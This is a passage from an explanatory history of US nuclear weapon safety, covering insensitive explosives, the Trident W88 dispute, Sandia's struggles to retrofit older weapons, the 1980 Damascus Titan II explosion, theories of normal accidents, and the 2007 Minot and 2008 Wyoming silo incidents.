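| Shock pressure | About 20,000 atmospheres | About 90,000 atmospheres |
| Speed of impact | About 100 miles per hour | About 1,200 to 1,300 miles per hour |

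The last row matters most for a bomber crash. A bomb that falls without a parachute hits the ground at several hundred miles an hour, well above the speed that can set off a conventional explosive. Setting off an insensitive explosive takes an impact at more than one and a half times the speed of sound. These are rough figures for the materials, and a real weapon can hit a rock or be crushed while burning. But the gap is so wide that the panel expected a conventional explosive to have a high probability of detonating in a violent crash or fire, and an insensitive one not to.

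Insensitive explosive contains only about two-thirds as much energy per pound as conventional explosive, so a designer needs about half as much again by weight to get the same energy. This makes the warhead larger and heavier for a given nuclear yield. An aircraft can usually carry a heavier bomb. The penalty is severe for an artillery shell, which has to fit a gun barrel six or eight inches wide, and a long-range missile loses range or has to carry fewer warheads.

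In 1978 the Senate Armed Services Committee strongly recommended the insensitive explosive for all future nuclear weapons. A weaker 1983 understanding between the Departments of Defense and Energy called for it in new weapons unless the design or the military's needs required the smaller, more energetic conventional kind. At the beginning of 1990 only a quarter of the stockpile had the insensitive explosive, partly because weapons typically stay in service for decades and partly because the exception kept the conventional kind in some new ones.

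### The Trident choice

The most disputed of these was the W88, the warhead for the Navy's Trident II submarine missile. In 1983 planners wanted the missile to carry eight W88s to its full range. According to the House Armed Services Committee panel, using the insensitive explosive would have meant a modest cut in each warhead's yield, perhaps 10% less range, or seven warheads instead of eight. The planners chose the conventional explosive and judged the loss of safety insignificant, because submarine missiles are kept at sea or on isolated bases and are never carried on bombers.

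The missile's layout made the judgement more doubtful. To keep the missile short, its designers had put the warheads in a ring around the third-stage rocket motor instead of on top of it, and the motor used a propellant that could detonate. If someone dropped the missile while loading it and the motor exploded, pieces could strike each warhead in the side at several points at once. One-point safety does not cover that case. The panel could not say how likely such an accident was to scatter plutonium or cause a nuclear yield, because nobody had done enough experiments to support an analysis.

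It also pointed out that one part of the remedy, changing the third stage to a propellant that burns but is very hard to detonate, would have reduced the missile's range by less than 4%. If arms control treaties reduced the number of warheads on each missile, a redesigned Trident II with every safety feature might fly further than the existing one.

The panel recommended an urgent review of whether to redesign the missile or keep the existing design. The Navy first made a simpler change, fitting the warheads after each missile was in its launch tube instead of loading missiles with their warheads attached. Kidder thought this removed the danger that a loading accident would set off the warheads, though he still supported a full study. He also noted that the panel had largely overlooked the W76, the warhead on the older Trident I missile. The W76 raised the same concerns, and the Navy had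 deployed far more of them.

Propellant that can't detonate can still burn. In September 1990, a Titan 4 rocket motor segment containing 270,000 pounds of this kind of propellant fell about 100 feet in a crane accident at Edwards Air Force Base in California and caught fire on impact. No nuclear weapon was involved, but such a fire would have severely tested any warhead nearby.

### Containing the plutonium in a fire

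An insensitive explosive keeps a burning weapon from detonating, but the plutonium may still melt and escape into the smoke. A fire-resistant pit encloses the plutonium in a metal shell meant to contain it, even when molten, for several hours in a jet fuel fire at about 1,000°C.

The shell can melt in burning missile propellant, which reaches around 2,000°C, or break open in a crash before the fire starts, and it is useless if the explosive detonates. So it protects mainly aircraft weapons that already have an insensitive explosive. The House Armed Services Committee panel considered the shell and insensitive explosive together the most important protection available against plutonium dispersal in aircraft accidents, and recommended both for every bomb and cruise missile carried by aircraft.

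Kidder disagreed about the pits. Five types of aircraft weapon already had the insensitive explosive but not the safer pit. Refitting them would mean taking apart a large number of weapons, making new pits and carrying out at least one nuclear test for each type. He proposed instead that, in peacetime, the military not transport these weapons by air or keep them on aircraft that were refuelling, starting their engines or standing close to a runway in use. About 84% of the accidents on the official list had involved aircraft, so this rule would remove most of the exposure at little cost.

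Kidder's alternative would have been quicker, and it had a precedent in 1968, when ending the flights improved safety more in a day than years of design work had. But it would have applied only in peacetime. In a crisis, the weapons would go back onto the bombers, crews would be in a hurry, and the rule would lapse just when an accident was most likely, while a fire-resistant pit would still be in place.

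The panel also wanted the laboratories to study sealed weapons that kept the plutonium physically apart from the explosive until arming, as the old capsule designs had. Kidder replied that the laboratories had been studying the idea for at least 15 years without a practical result, and that the extra size, weight and complexity were hard to justify.

### Which warheads still lack it

In 1991 Kidder graded every American warhead from A to D by its safety features. He then excluded those due for retirement and the short-range weapons he expected to be withdrawn from Europe. Almost everything left had both modern electrical safety and the insensitive explosive: several versions of the B61 bomb, the B83 bomb, the W80 cruise missile warhead and the W87 on the MX missile. Only the W87 and the B83 also had fire-resistant pits. The W76 and W88 warheads on submarine missiles and the W78 on the land-based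 Minuteman III still used the conventional explosive.

Those three warheads were still in service in the 2020s, and the government kept the conventional explosive in the W76 and the W88 when it refurbished them. Kidder had estimated that replacing all three with safer warheads would take ten to twenty nuclear tests, because any change to the explosive in a warhead would need at least one. The United States has not carried out a nuclear test since 1992, so a new combination of explosive and nuclear parts would have to enter service without the kind of test used since the 1950s to determine one-point safety.

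That leaves designs that the laboratories tested with the insensitive explosive before 1992. Kidder suggested replacing the W78 on the Minuteman III with the W87, and the government has since adopted a version of the idea. The W87-1, in development to replace the W78, draws on the tested W87 design and uses the insensitive explosive.

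## Why did known safety improvements take decades to reach the stockpile?

Better electrical safety spread as slowly as the safer explosive. By about 1972 Sandia had made ENDS the standard for every weapon it began to develop. According to Stevens, the first weapon with most of the modern features, a version of the B61 bomb, entered production in late 1977. In 1990 the House Armed Services Committee's panel found that only about half of the stockpile had ENDS.

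Part of the delay was unavoidable, because weapons take years to develop and then serve for decades, and a standard for new designs did not make the thousands already in service any safer. But the government could refit, replace or retire those weapons, or keep them off aircraft that stood ready to fly. Sandia proposed all four measures in 1974.

### The Fowler letter

Robert Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in September 1973. By the end of the year he had worked out what the laboratory's tests on burned and crushed components meant for weapons already in the field. He considered aircraft bombs a high safety risk, especially those on quick-reaction alert, which were kept loaded on planes ready for immediate take-off. He proposed refitting four types, and his vice president, Glenn Fowler, agreed.

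Fowler and Peurifoy's own colleagues were the first to resist their plan to refit older weapons. When Sandia's top managers heard it on 1 February 1974, reactions ranged from indifference to open opposition. Two vice presidents, Tom Cook and Al Narath, argued that a refit would imply that Sandia had been imperfect, that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones, and that the effort belonged in research. In April Fowler and Peurifoy took the proposal to Washington, where Major General Ernest Graves, who oversaw the weapons programme for the Atomic Energy Commission, listened passively.

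The two men then decided to put their concerns on record. On 15 November 1974, Fowler wrote to Graves recommending a ten-year joint programme to retire or refit seven types of weapon and replace four more with new designs. In the meantime, he wanted the government to tell the Secretary of Defense about the risks and to limit quick-reaction alert with these weapons to missions "absolutely required for national security reasons".

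Some people in the Pentagon called it the Halloween letter because it had shocked Don Cotter, the defense secretary's assistant for atomic energy, who had worked at Sandia. Cotter and Graves came to see the burned hardware, and Stan Spray, whose group had done the tests, explained it to them. By Stevens's account, both men reacted angrily. Cotter's executive secretary, Colonel Richard Brodie, took the warning better and soon arranged for the B77 bomb, the only new weapon then in development, to use insensitive high explosive. He later retired from the Air Force, joined Sandia and wrote its 1987 safety review.

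Stevens thinks only the 1957 Klee board had an influence on weapon safety comparable to the letter's. The letter certainly achieved more than the April briefing. In May 1975, mainly in response to the letter, the Defense Department agreed to a joint review of the whole stockpile. A general can leave a briefing without replying, but a dated letter that names a danger and a remedy stays in the files, where investigators would find it after an accident. Still, the recipient of such a letter only has to respond, and he can do that by ordering a study.

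### "Do more studies"

Each armed service set up a working group for the review, as did the civilian agency that had just taken over the Atomic Energy Commission's weapons work. Spray and a Sandia colleague, Jay Grear, persuaded the groups to share one definition of modern safety standards, one scale for rating hardware, and an index that ranked accidents by severity and likelihood. Stevens praises the quality of the analysis and credits it partly to the services and laboratories choosing members for their technical skill.

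The reviewers still could not say how unsafe any weapon was. According to the National Security Archive's summary of Brodie's review, this uncertainty could have justified replacing the entire stockpile, but senior officials concluded that it was acceptable to "do more studies" and let safety improve gradually as better weapons arrived, because no weapon had ever detonated by accident. Sandia's experts found this "laissez-faire" approach disturbing.

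The officials had reasons to wait for replacement weapons, and waiting was sensible if the danger of an accidental detonation was small. Refits would compete with new weapons for the same factories. They could mean shipping weapons back and forth, and Stevens himself thought moving weapons was perhaps the programme's greatest risk of plutonium dispersal. Commanders also relied on alert bombers to survive a surprise attack.

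But the clean record could not show that the danger was small. Suppose the chance of a nuclear detonation in each accident was either one in a million, the limit Walske set, or 10,000 times higher, at one in 100. The official list has about twenty accidents between late 1957 and the mid-1970s. A clean record across all of them was almost certain at the lower chance and still about 80% likely at the higher one. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should have ended up only about 55% confident in the lower figure.

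Officials who relied on the clean record also had no reason to act until it was too late. Each year without an accidental nuclear detonation strengthened the argument for waiting, and only such a detonation could refute it. Weaver quotes the physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and wrote that, in Russian roulette, a safe first shot is "little comfort for the next".

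The engineers argued that nobody could predict what the old hardware would do in a fire, not that a detonation was likely, and they had charred circuit boards to support this. By mid-1985 they had given about 245 briefings to audiences that included some 800 people from outside Sandia. In the early 1980s the Air Force's inspector general asked a consultant, Harold Smith, to assess the evidence. Smith replied that the old hardware was quite predictable, because short circuits to ground would make the weapon a dud. Spray's group had been testing that assumption since 1969, and Stevens calls Smith's opinion "incredibly naïve".

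The officials' argument was weakest on the interim restriction Fowler had requested. Unlike a refit, taking a bomb off a parked aircraft required no money or factory time. It did reduce readiness, which commanders could weigh against the risk. Brodie later concluded that, as long as the military saw a need to keep assembled weapons on combat-ready systems, nobody could claim "in an absolute sense" to be taking every action for safety.

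### Accepted in principle

After joining Sandia, Brodie began turning the review into a schedule in the autumn of 1977, matching the worst safety concerns to retirements, refits and replacements that the factories could carry out. The plan passed through two levels of the new Department of Energy before it reached the Pentagon in September 1978. Sandia's studies identified four weapons that needed "time urgent" attention: the B28 and B53 bombs, the Nike-Hercules anti-aircraft missile and the Genie air-to-air rocket.

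On 20 March 1979 the Defense Department endorsed the goal in principle, but said it preferred replacing weapons and would accept refits only if they did not interfere with the production of new ones. It agreed to two proposed refits, asked for more study of ten other weapon systems and recommended leaving out 17. The government eventually carried out three refits, and met the plan's objectives for six weapons by changing deployments and retiring weapons early. In his 1987 review, Brodie credited the programme with improving the safety of the stockpile, but he was still worried about the four urgent weapons.

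The preference for replacing old weapons had a weakness because the replacements could be cancelled. In December 1977 the government cancelled the B77 because it cost too much. Brodie had required that bomb to use the safer explosive. Some people at Livermore blamed ENDS for pricing new weapons "out of the market", although later reviews traced the cost to the many new technologies used throughout the design. In 1989 Sandia was still using the B28 as its example of an old weapon that a B-52 could carry.

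Lack of money also delayed improvements. In April 1980 Sandia's president, Morgan Sparks, told the House Armed Services Committee that the budget did not include the funds requested for the improvement programme. Weaver writes that, even into the 1980s, changes that design engineers thought rather urgent routinely took years or decades to win military approval and congressional funding.

Changes to operations could come faster. In the months after the Damascus missile explosion of September 1980, Peurifoy briefed a retired Air Force general who knew the service's chief of staff, and then briefed the inspector general. By Stevens's account, the inspector general's interest led to better fire-fighting at bomber bases and changes in how alert crews started B-52 engines. These measures made a fire less likely to reach the old bombs but did not change the bombs themselves.

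### The right to disagree

The government had meanwhile created several channels for objections like Sandia's. From 1960, military safety groups with one civilian voting member studied each weapon system before it entered service. All members signed the report, and anyone who disagreed could add a minority opinion. Sandia's staff could only advise, so they had to persuade a voting member to adopt their view. In the first 15 years, members filed about 50 minority opinions, more than 90% of them from the civilian member. In about 30% of cases, at least one military member joined him.

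In the best-known case, which began in 1970, three members of a group reviewing the Navy's Polaris missile warned that a knowledgeable crew member might be able to tamper with the launch circuits. The Navy proposed some fixes, and the two military dissenters withdrew. Richard Shay of the Atomic Energy Commission persisted alone, arranged a demonstration and took the matter to Walske. The Navy eventually had to make fleet-wide changes costing millions of dollars, and in 1974 Shay's agency raised his salary. Shay succeeded because he had physical evidence and a senior official willing to act on it.

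Sandia also kept its assessors somewhat apart from its designers. It gathered its reliability assessors into one group in 1951 and set up a separate safety department in 1968. Stevens, who ran the department, says sound assessment requires committed management, some independence for the assessors and, most importantly, deep knowledge of the relevant science. He insists that a laboratory's director should present its safety findings to the government, so that they do not become a specialist's private opinion. The Fowler letter fits this pattern, since Spray's safety group produced the evidence and the managers responsible for building weapons put their names to the warning.

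Civilian control of the laboratories was another protection. The government studied moving weapons work into the Defense Department in 1975–76 and again in 1979–80, and both times left it where it was. Stevens helped write the paper defending this arrangement, under which the two departments judged safety separately. But the Secretary of Defense approved the safety rules for each weapon system, and the departments disagreed about whether he needed the civilian agency's consent or only its comments. They took about 13 years to negotiate a memorandum on their shared responsibilities, finishing in 1983. In 1977, a year before Brodie's plan arrived, Cotter cut the nuclear safety staff on his liaison committee from three officers to one.

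Civilian officials could be obstructive too. In 1977 the Air Force planned to load the new B61 onto the F-4, an old fighter that could not send the bomb all its arming signals. Under the proposed rules, ground crews would bypass one of the bomb's two safety components for as long as the aircraft stood on alert. Sandia objected that stray voltages had been a problem on F-4s several times in four years. In response, the Department of Energy's headquarters told Sandia to stop writing to it directly. Stevens obtained a special review, at which Sandia's representative argued in writing that crews could wait until just before take-off to bypass the component. The reviewers recommended approving the rules anyway, and Sandia let the matter drop, partly because the F-4 would soon lose the mission.

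A yearly report to the president gave the laboratories a way around obstruction at lower levels. President Nixon asked for the report in 1970, and at first it covered only safety rules. In 1976 Stevens rewrote a section to describe the laboratories' own work on safety, security and control. He thought the main benefit was that Sandia had to agree each year on an official position, which the lab's president could then repeat to Congress.

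### The W69

Sandia used nearly all of these channels in its dispute over the W69, the warhead on the SRAM-A, a short-range missile that bombers carried on alert. By 1989 the issue was about 15 years old. Stevens's account is the fullest, though he took Sandia's side and admits that others may interpret the events differently.

*Nuclear Weapons Surety*, the U.S. Departments of Defense and Energy's joint report to the president for 1987, called the recently created Nuclear Weapons Council "a key player" in surety. The council had three members, two from the Pentagon and one from the Department of Energy. On 26 February 1988 Peurifoy, by then a vice president, wrote to the acting head of the Energy Department's weapons programme, Troy Wade, asking him to bring the council to Sandia for a briefing on its older weapons. He received no reply. In March Sandia's president, Irwin Welber, raised the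 problem with Wade's superior, who agreed it was serious and referred him back to Wade. Wade and his Pentagon counterpart, Robert Barker, then exchanged letters that Stevens calls evasive.

That summer a review group led by Gordon Moe, a consultant to the Energy Department, found that attention to safety had waned. It warned that the potential for an accident would "remain unacceptably high" until the government resolved the issues. In early 1989, Welber's staff drafted another warning, addressed to Wade's superior. Welber, hoping to preserve good relations, softened it and sent it to Wade instead. This warning achieved nothing because it went only to Wade, who had already ignored one and did not answer.

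On 1 March 1989, Peurifoy had Sandia's lawyers investigate whether the laboratory had done enough to make its concerns known. Sandia passed this review, known as the Murder Board, and cited the yearly reports to the president as part of its defence. That record could protect Sandia from blame after an accident, but it had not changed the weapons the bombers carried.

In April, Senator John Glenn happened to be in New Mexico to campaign for a colleague, and he visited Sandia and heard Peurifoy's briefing. Glenn, who was about to see the new energy secretary, James Watkins, at another weapons site, asked whether Watkins knew about the problem. Moe was then hired to brief Watkins and the new defense secretary, Dick Cheney, and insisted that Peurifoy attend. Peurifoy's boss at first refused to pay for the trip. Narath, who had opposed the 1974 refits and was now Sandia's president, wanted Peurifoy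 at a staff meeting that day but eventually let him go.

In the autumn the Nuclear Weapons Council formed the safety committee that Moe's group had proposed more than a year earlier, and it ordered a study of the W69. The civilian member of the military safety group had already filed a minority opinion that the weapon did not meet the standards. Barker specified that the study estimate numerical probabilities, although the Energy Department had long held that the old hardware was too unpredictable for such estimates. Junior officers on Barker's and Wade's staffs resisted mentioning the W69 in the next yearly report. Nixon had wanted these reports at the start of each year, but the two departments' *Nuclear Weapons Surety* (1989), which covered 1988, is dated September 1989.

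In the spring of 1990 the directors of all three weapons laboratories told members of Congress that they were concerned about the W69. The *Washington Post* reported the dispute on 25 May. In June Cheney took the missile off alert until the study was complete, and the House Armed Services Committee appointed Drell's panel. The study, published in July, found the weapon's safety inadequate. This agreed with the minority opinion but did not independently prove Sandia's case, because the study relied on the kind of calculation that Sandia's engineers had said could not be trusted for this hardware. In December Cheney made the peacetime ban permanent. Fowler had requested much the same measure for other weapons 16 years earlier, and it took only weeks to put into effect once a defense secretary wanted it.

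Stevens credits persistence, Glenn's visit and the leak to the press with settling the matter, and rejects the common view that the laboratory directors' testimony did so. He also believes Moe's zeal displeased people in the military and its contractors. Moe left his firm and went back to university.

### After the Drell panel

Drell's panel gave the public its first broad unclassified account of how the government managed weapon safety. It called for a joint policy from the Defense and Energy departments and a strategy for making the stockpile safer by retiring old weapons, improving them or replacing them with new designs. In 1991 Cheney and Watkins issued the policy statement, which described safety as of "paramount importance" but set no schedule for improvements.

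The new safety committee lasted about five years. Stevens writes that two of its early issues, one of them the W69, divided the members along departmental lines. On its parent body, the council's standing committee, the Defense Department could outvote the Energy Department five to one, and the Energy Department had no veto. In early 1994 officials proposed merging the two committees for efficiency. Richard Hahn, the Energy Department's original member of the safety committee, objected in writing that this would cripple safety work, but the merger went ahead that summer.

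By then many of the old weapons were leaving service. Harold Smith, the consultant who had thought burned hardware would behave predictably, was now the Pentagon's senior official for nuclear weapons. In March 1994 he told Congress that the stockpile was becoming safer and more reliable "simply because we are retiring older weapons", according to testimony quoted by the Los Alamos Study Group the following year.

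## What did the Damascus explosion of 1980 show that warhead design could not fix?

The last accident on the official list of 32 happened in a missile silo near Damascus, Arkansas, on the night of 18 September 1980. The silo held a Titan II, the largest missile in the American force, with a nine-megaton W53 warhead. According to The Mobility Forum's *AMC Heritage* (2020), a crew could launch a Titan II in under a minute. Earlier long-range missiles had to be loaded with liquid oxygen just before launch, but the Titan II's propellants could stay in its tanks for years. As with the sealed pit, the military gained readiness by keeping the dangerous ingredients together all the time. The missile's fuel and its oxidiser, the chemical that supplies oxygen for burning, ignite on contact.

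### The dropped socket

At about 6:30 p.m., two airmen were checking the pressure in one of the missile's oxidiser tanks. *Titan missile crisis* (Hartsell, 2006), a local newspaper account, puts this at the end of a 16-hour day. Air Force rules had recently started requiring a torque wrench for the job, but the airmen had a ratchet wrench that had been used as a doorstop, according to Arkansas Online's *Titan II Missile Silo Explosion 09.19.1980* (2015). David Powell, who was using it, later said he was already below ground in his protective suit when he noticed the mistake, and he decided to carry on.

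The socket, which weighed almost nine pounds, came off the wrench, rolled off the work platform, fell 70 or 80 feet, bounced and pierced the fuel tank in the missile's first stage. Fuel vapour began to fill the silo, where a spark could ignite it. The leaking tank also supported everything above it, including a full oxidiser tank, the second stage and the warhead. If the fuel tank buckled as it emptied, the oxidiser could pour onto the fuel.

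In *Command and Control*, Schlosser describes a launch crew confused by warning lights that seemed to contradict one another, partly because the airmen reported a cloud of vapour before they mentioned the socket. By 9 p.m. the crew had left the site, according to the Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *Titan II Missile Explosion (1980)*, and nobody outside could read the tank pressure gauges, which were in the underground control centre. Sergeant Jeff Kennedy went back in against orders to read them. Meanwhile, security police began moving some 1,400 residents out of the area.

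Lieutenant General Lloyd Leavitt, the second in command of Strategic Air Command, directed the response by telephone from Nebraska. Early the next morning the Air Force sent in two airmen to measure the vapour. Nobody was inside to unlock the doors, so they cut through the fence and broke in with a crowbar and bolt cutters. Their air ran low before they could reach the instruments, and Kennedy and Senior Airman David Livingston took over. When their detectors showed an explosive atmosphere, their superiors ordered them out. They were then told to turn on an exhaust fan, and Livingston went back to do it.

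At about 3 a.m., some eight and a half hours after the socket fell, the vapour exploded. An electrical arc in the fan probably set it off. Livingston died of his injuries, and 21 others were hurt. The blast threw the 740-ton silo door about 600 feet according to the Encyclopedia of Arkansas (2011), or a quarter of a mile according to Hartsell. The second stage and the warhead flew out of the silo, and the second stage exploded in the air.

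### How close was the warhead to detonating?

The W53 landed about 100 feet from the complex's gate. Recovery crews found it intact, with no radioactive contamination, and the Air Force sent it to the Pantex weapons plant in Texas.

The warhead had none of the newer safety features. It dated from the early 1960s, before Sandia had developed stronglinks and weaklinks, and it used conventional high explosive. The B53 bomb, which had much the same warhead design, was one of the four weapons that Sandia's studies in the late 1970s had marked as urgent.

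The warhead's main protection was that nobody had begun a launch. A missile warhead of that generation could not fire without power, arming signals and the acceleration of a real flight. Accidents can imitate such conditions, as Goldsboro showed. An explosion does produce violent acceleration, but only for a moment, while a rocket accelerates for minutes.

The chemical explosive was probably the greater danger. An object that falls 350 feet lands at about 100 miles per hour, and by Livermore's figures conventional explosive can detonate on impact at roughly that speed. If the W53 rose higher than 350 feet, only its casing, the angle of its landing and the softness of the ground can explain why the explosive did not go off. If it had gone off, one-point safety should have prevented a nuclear yield, but the explosion could have scattered radioactive material over the people around the silo.

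Air Force officials told the governor, Bill Clinton, that no nuclear explosion could have occurred, and publicly called the chance next to impossible. Schlosser, drawing on Sandia engineers such as Peurifoy, regards that assurance as an illusion, because nobody could predict how hardware of that age would behave in a fire. On the known evidence, Damascus was much further from a nuclear detonation than Goldsboro, where the firing sequence ran almost to the end. But officials could not have known that night that the warhead would stay safe, and the official accident summary, which *The Broken Arrow Project* reproduces, contains no details of the warhead's switches.

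### Outside the warhead

Modern electrical safety features would have made the W53 warhead safer, but Livingston would still have died. The fuel vapour that killed him came from the missile and could explode without a signal to any detonator.

The Titan II had a record of such accidents. In August 1965, a fire in another Arkansas silo killed 53 workers who were modifying it. In January 1978, an oxidiser leak at the Damascus complex sent a toxic cloud 3,000 feet long across a highway. That August, another leak killed two airmen in Kansas. All three happened during work on the silos or their propellants, when people and machinery came closest to the tanks.

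Routine work had endangered warheads on other missiles too. AP's *Details of South Dakota nuclear-missile accident released* recounts that in December 1964 an airman's screwdriver caused a short circuit in a South Dakota silo. The resulting explosion knocked off the missile's cone, which contained the warhead, and the cone fell 75 feet to the bottom of the silo. The public did not learn of the accident for years.

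The Titan II was also wearing out. It had gone on alert in 1963, and Schlosser describes leaking propellant fittings, worn protective suits and vapour detectors that often didn't work. Around 1981, engineers tested an ageing Titan II in another silo of the same Arkansas squadron and concluded that it would launch successfully. That result addressed the "always" half of the requirement, but a missile that can launch successfully can still endanger the people who maintain it.

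The Air Force replaced a colonel. It first praised Kennedy as a hero, then reprimanded him for disobeying the order to stay out. An official review judged the Titan II basically safe and called for improvements in equipment and procedures. The Air Force never repaired the Damascus silo. In October 1981 the Reagan administration announced that it would retire the missile, and the last one left alert in 1987. Retiring the missile removed the hazard because its successors in the land-based force burned solid fuel, which cannot leak out of a punctured tank as vapour.

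### Are some accidents normal?

Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, had begun working on a general explanation of such accidents after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that two properties together make serious accidents inevitable in the long run:

- **Interactive complexity.** Parts of the system affect one another in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators cannot see at the time.
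- **Tight coupling.** One step follows another quickly or in a fixed order, so people have little time or slack to stop a failure from spreading.

Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they come from the nature of the system, though they may still be rare. He did not think that more safeguards would solve the problem, because each one adds parts and connections that can interact in new ways. He also argued that no organisation can fully meet the demands of a system that is both complex and tightly coupled, because complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires central control and drilled responses. He concluded that society should give up nuclear weapons and nuclear power.

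At Damascus, evacuating the control centre protected the crew, but the Air Force lost its pressure readings and airmen later had to break in through locked doors. The fan that was supposed to clear the fuel vapour probably ignited it. A general hundreds of miles away made the decisions, and the men who could see the silo had to wait for his orders.

However, the coupling was looser than in Perrow's clearest cases. The Air Force had more than eight hours, and it could have kept everyone away and accepted the loss of the missile. The tank might still have collapsed and caused an explosion, but Livingston would not have been in the complex, so his death depended on a decision as well as on the system.

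High-reliability theorists are more hopeful. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that ran dangerous technology with very few serious accidents, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They found that leaders put safety first, people and equipment backed one another up, and staff trained constantly and learned from errors. The organisations also seemed to escape Perrow's dilemma by shifting authority when conditions changed. On a carrier, even a junior sailor who sees a hazard on the deck can stop aircraft from landing.

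The theory is hard to test because, when a supposedly reliable organisation has a disaster, a supporter can reply that it had stopped meeting the theory's conditions. The Titan force, with its long shifts and worn equipment, probably never met them. It is more useful to ask whether organisations can keep meeting the conditions for decades, including during long periods when nothing goes wrong.

### Sagan's comparison

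Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, compared the theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using records of American nuclear forces during the Cuban missile crisis and of later false warnings of attack. He found a long series of near misses that fitted Perrow's theory better, even though the forces had looked like a good case for high-reliability theory because they had enormous resources, strict discipline and no accidental nuclear detonation.

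He draws a different lesson from the Thule crash of 1968. The B-52 was there to watch the base's radar station, which gave warning of a Soviet missile attack. If the station stopped transmitting, the crew could report whether the cause was an attack or a broken cable, so the bomber served as a backup. But it also created a new way for the warning system to fail. If the bomber had crashed into the station, it could have knocked out the radar and the backup together, and if one of its hydrogen bombs had exploded there, it would have looked like the start of a war.

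Sagan also found that organisations learned poorly from such events. Officers had careers, budgets and public confidence to protect, and they often reported a near miss as proof that the safeguards worked. As at Goldsboro, such a report can be accurate but misleading about how close the event came to disaster.

Sagan's evidence has limits too. He studied nuclear forces in unusual detail, so he would have found more near misses than someone studying less closely documented organisations. None of these events led to an accidental war, and Sagan acknowledged that a supporter of high-reliability theory can take this as evidence that the many layers of protection worked.

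### Six warheads from Minot

On 30 August 2007 a B-52 took off from Minot, an Air Force base in North Dakota, with six nuclear warheads on board that nobody involved knew were there. It landed in Louisiana, at Barksdale Air Force Base. The Air Force was supposed to have removed the W80-1 warheads from the cruise missiles it was moving to Barksdale. The aircraft carried 12 missiles, six on a rack under each wing, and the missiles on one rack still had their warheads.

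The error began when staff at Minot changed the schedule, replacing one of the two pylons with another whose parts were closer to expiry. Major General Douglas Raaberg, in *Commander Directed Report of Investigation*, found that supervisors ignored their signed weekly schedule and worked from informal slides that a very junior airman had prepared. The slides stopped listing the replacement pylon and again listed the original, which nobody had emptied. A crew fetched it from its shelter on 29 August.

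Four groups then had to check the missiles, and none did so properly: the crew that opened the shelter, the crew that towed the pylons, the aircraft's crew chief and the flight crew. The first check should have taken about 45 minutes, but crews had become used to hitching up the trailer before it was finished. The B-52's radar navigator looked at only one missile, which was on the pylon without warheads. Staff at Minot had once marked empty missiles with placards and orange cones, but by 2007 they used a single sheet of paper, according to the Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008).

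The four checks were not independent, because all the groups wrongly believed that the missiles were empty and each could assume that another had checked. This was a common-cause failure, with trust as the common cause. A fifth check by people who shared the belief would have helped very little.

Perrow's theory fits this case poorly, because the task was simple and the crews had plenty of time. High-reliability theory fits much better, because the case is an example of what happens when an organisation stops meeting the theory's conditions. The board blamed more than a decade of declining attention to nuclear work after the Cold War, and noted that official reports had warned of the decline in 1995, 1998 and 2006 with little lasting response. Inspections had missed it as well. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking* reports that General Larry Welch, who led the board's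 study, told a committee that the inspections had shrunk in scope until they no longer showed whether a unit was ready.

A crew at Barksdale found the warheads by following the required procedure, which supports the idea that backups work when people take each check seriously. The weapon's design also limited the danger. Raaberg established that the B-52's crew could not have armed or launched the missiles, though in an emergency they could have dropped them without knowing what they were. The W80 also had modern electrical safety and insensitive explosive, but no component inside a warhead can track the warhead's location.

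### A fire nobody noticed

Nine months later, on 23 May 2008, thunderstorms cut the power to several Minuteman III silos near F. E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming. At 4:34 p.m. one silo sent the launch crew the alarms that normally follow a power cut. Four minutes later the missile's suspension system sent an alarm. Most of the alarms cleared within about six hours, and the crew reported the two that remained. On 28 May a maintenance team went to investigate and found the equipment room black with soot.

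The U.S. Air Force's *Missile Accident Investigation Board Report* reconstructs what happened:

1. Workers modified a battery charger to remove toxic chemicals and left one electrical connection loose. A team installed the charger in the silo in March 2008.
2. The loose connection made the charger overcharge the backup batteries, which gave off hydrogen.
3. A new cooling system, installed in December 2007, had ended the supply of fresh air that would have diluted the gas.
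4. After the power cut, a spark or fire in the charger ignited the hydrogen.
5. The flames spread to a plastic shotgun case, whose cut holes exposed its foam lining, and to duct tape wrapped around cables leading to the missile.

A 2002 study had concluded that removing the fresh air would not significantly increase the risk. After the fire, one analysis estimated that the hydrogen could have reached a flammable level only if less than 2.1 cubic feet of air a minute was leaking from the room. The old system had supplied 5 cubic feet a minute, so if the estimate is right, it might well have prevented the fire despite the loose connection. But none of the analyses considered whether hydrogen had collected in pockets, so the margin may have been smaller.

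This is the interactive complexity that Perrow described. Removing toxic chemicals and modernising the cooling were both reasonable changes, and an inspection a month before the fire found nothing wrong. Together they created a danger that the alarms could not distinguish from a power cut with a minor fault. But the coupling was loose enough that the fire burned out by itself. It caused about $1 million in damage, injured nobody and left the warhead unharmed. The missile was on alert, and for five days the launch crew had no reason to think that its silo had burned.

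The board named the loose connection as the cause and found that no human factors had substantially contributed, although it thought a technician had probably failed to fasten a nut. A tighter nut would have prevented this fire, but somebody also has to examine how separate changes to a silo affect one another. The 2002 study, which looked for this hazard, shows how difficult that is.

### What the Air Force did next

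Officials did not treat Minot as proof of safety. In June 2008, Defense Secretary Robert Gates dismissed the Air Force's civilian and military heads and appointed a Task Force on Nuclear Weapons Management, which reported a "serious erosion" of expertise and discipline. The Air Force began 100 corrective steps. The Washington Times (2009) reported that the Air Force failed five of its 22 surety inspections in 2008, though failures can rise because inspectors become stricter or crews become worse.

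This response was better than one would expect from Sagan's theory. But the facts had become public within days, and outsiders did much of the investigating. The three earlier warnings, which had not followed an embarrassing incident, had changed little.

The reforms also created problems. In 2011 the Defense Science Board reported that decisions to avoid very small technical risks were exposing maintenance staff to far greater ones. Hans Kristensen writes in *Defense Science Board* that the same review found progress but recommended fewer inspections of bomber and missile units.

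## Does the absence of an accidental nuclear explosion show that the regime worked?

No American nuclear weapon has ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion, but engineers had many precursors to learn from, which are accidents and near misses that complete part of the path to the worst outcome. Weaver counts five accidents in 1950 and more than 30 accidents and incidents over the next ten years. Engineers also caused failures on purpose by burning and crushing components in laboratories.

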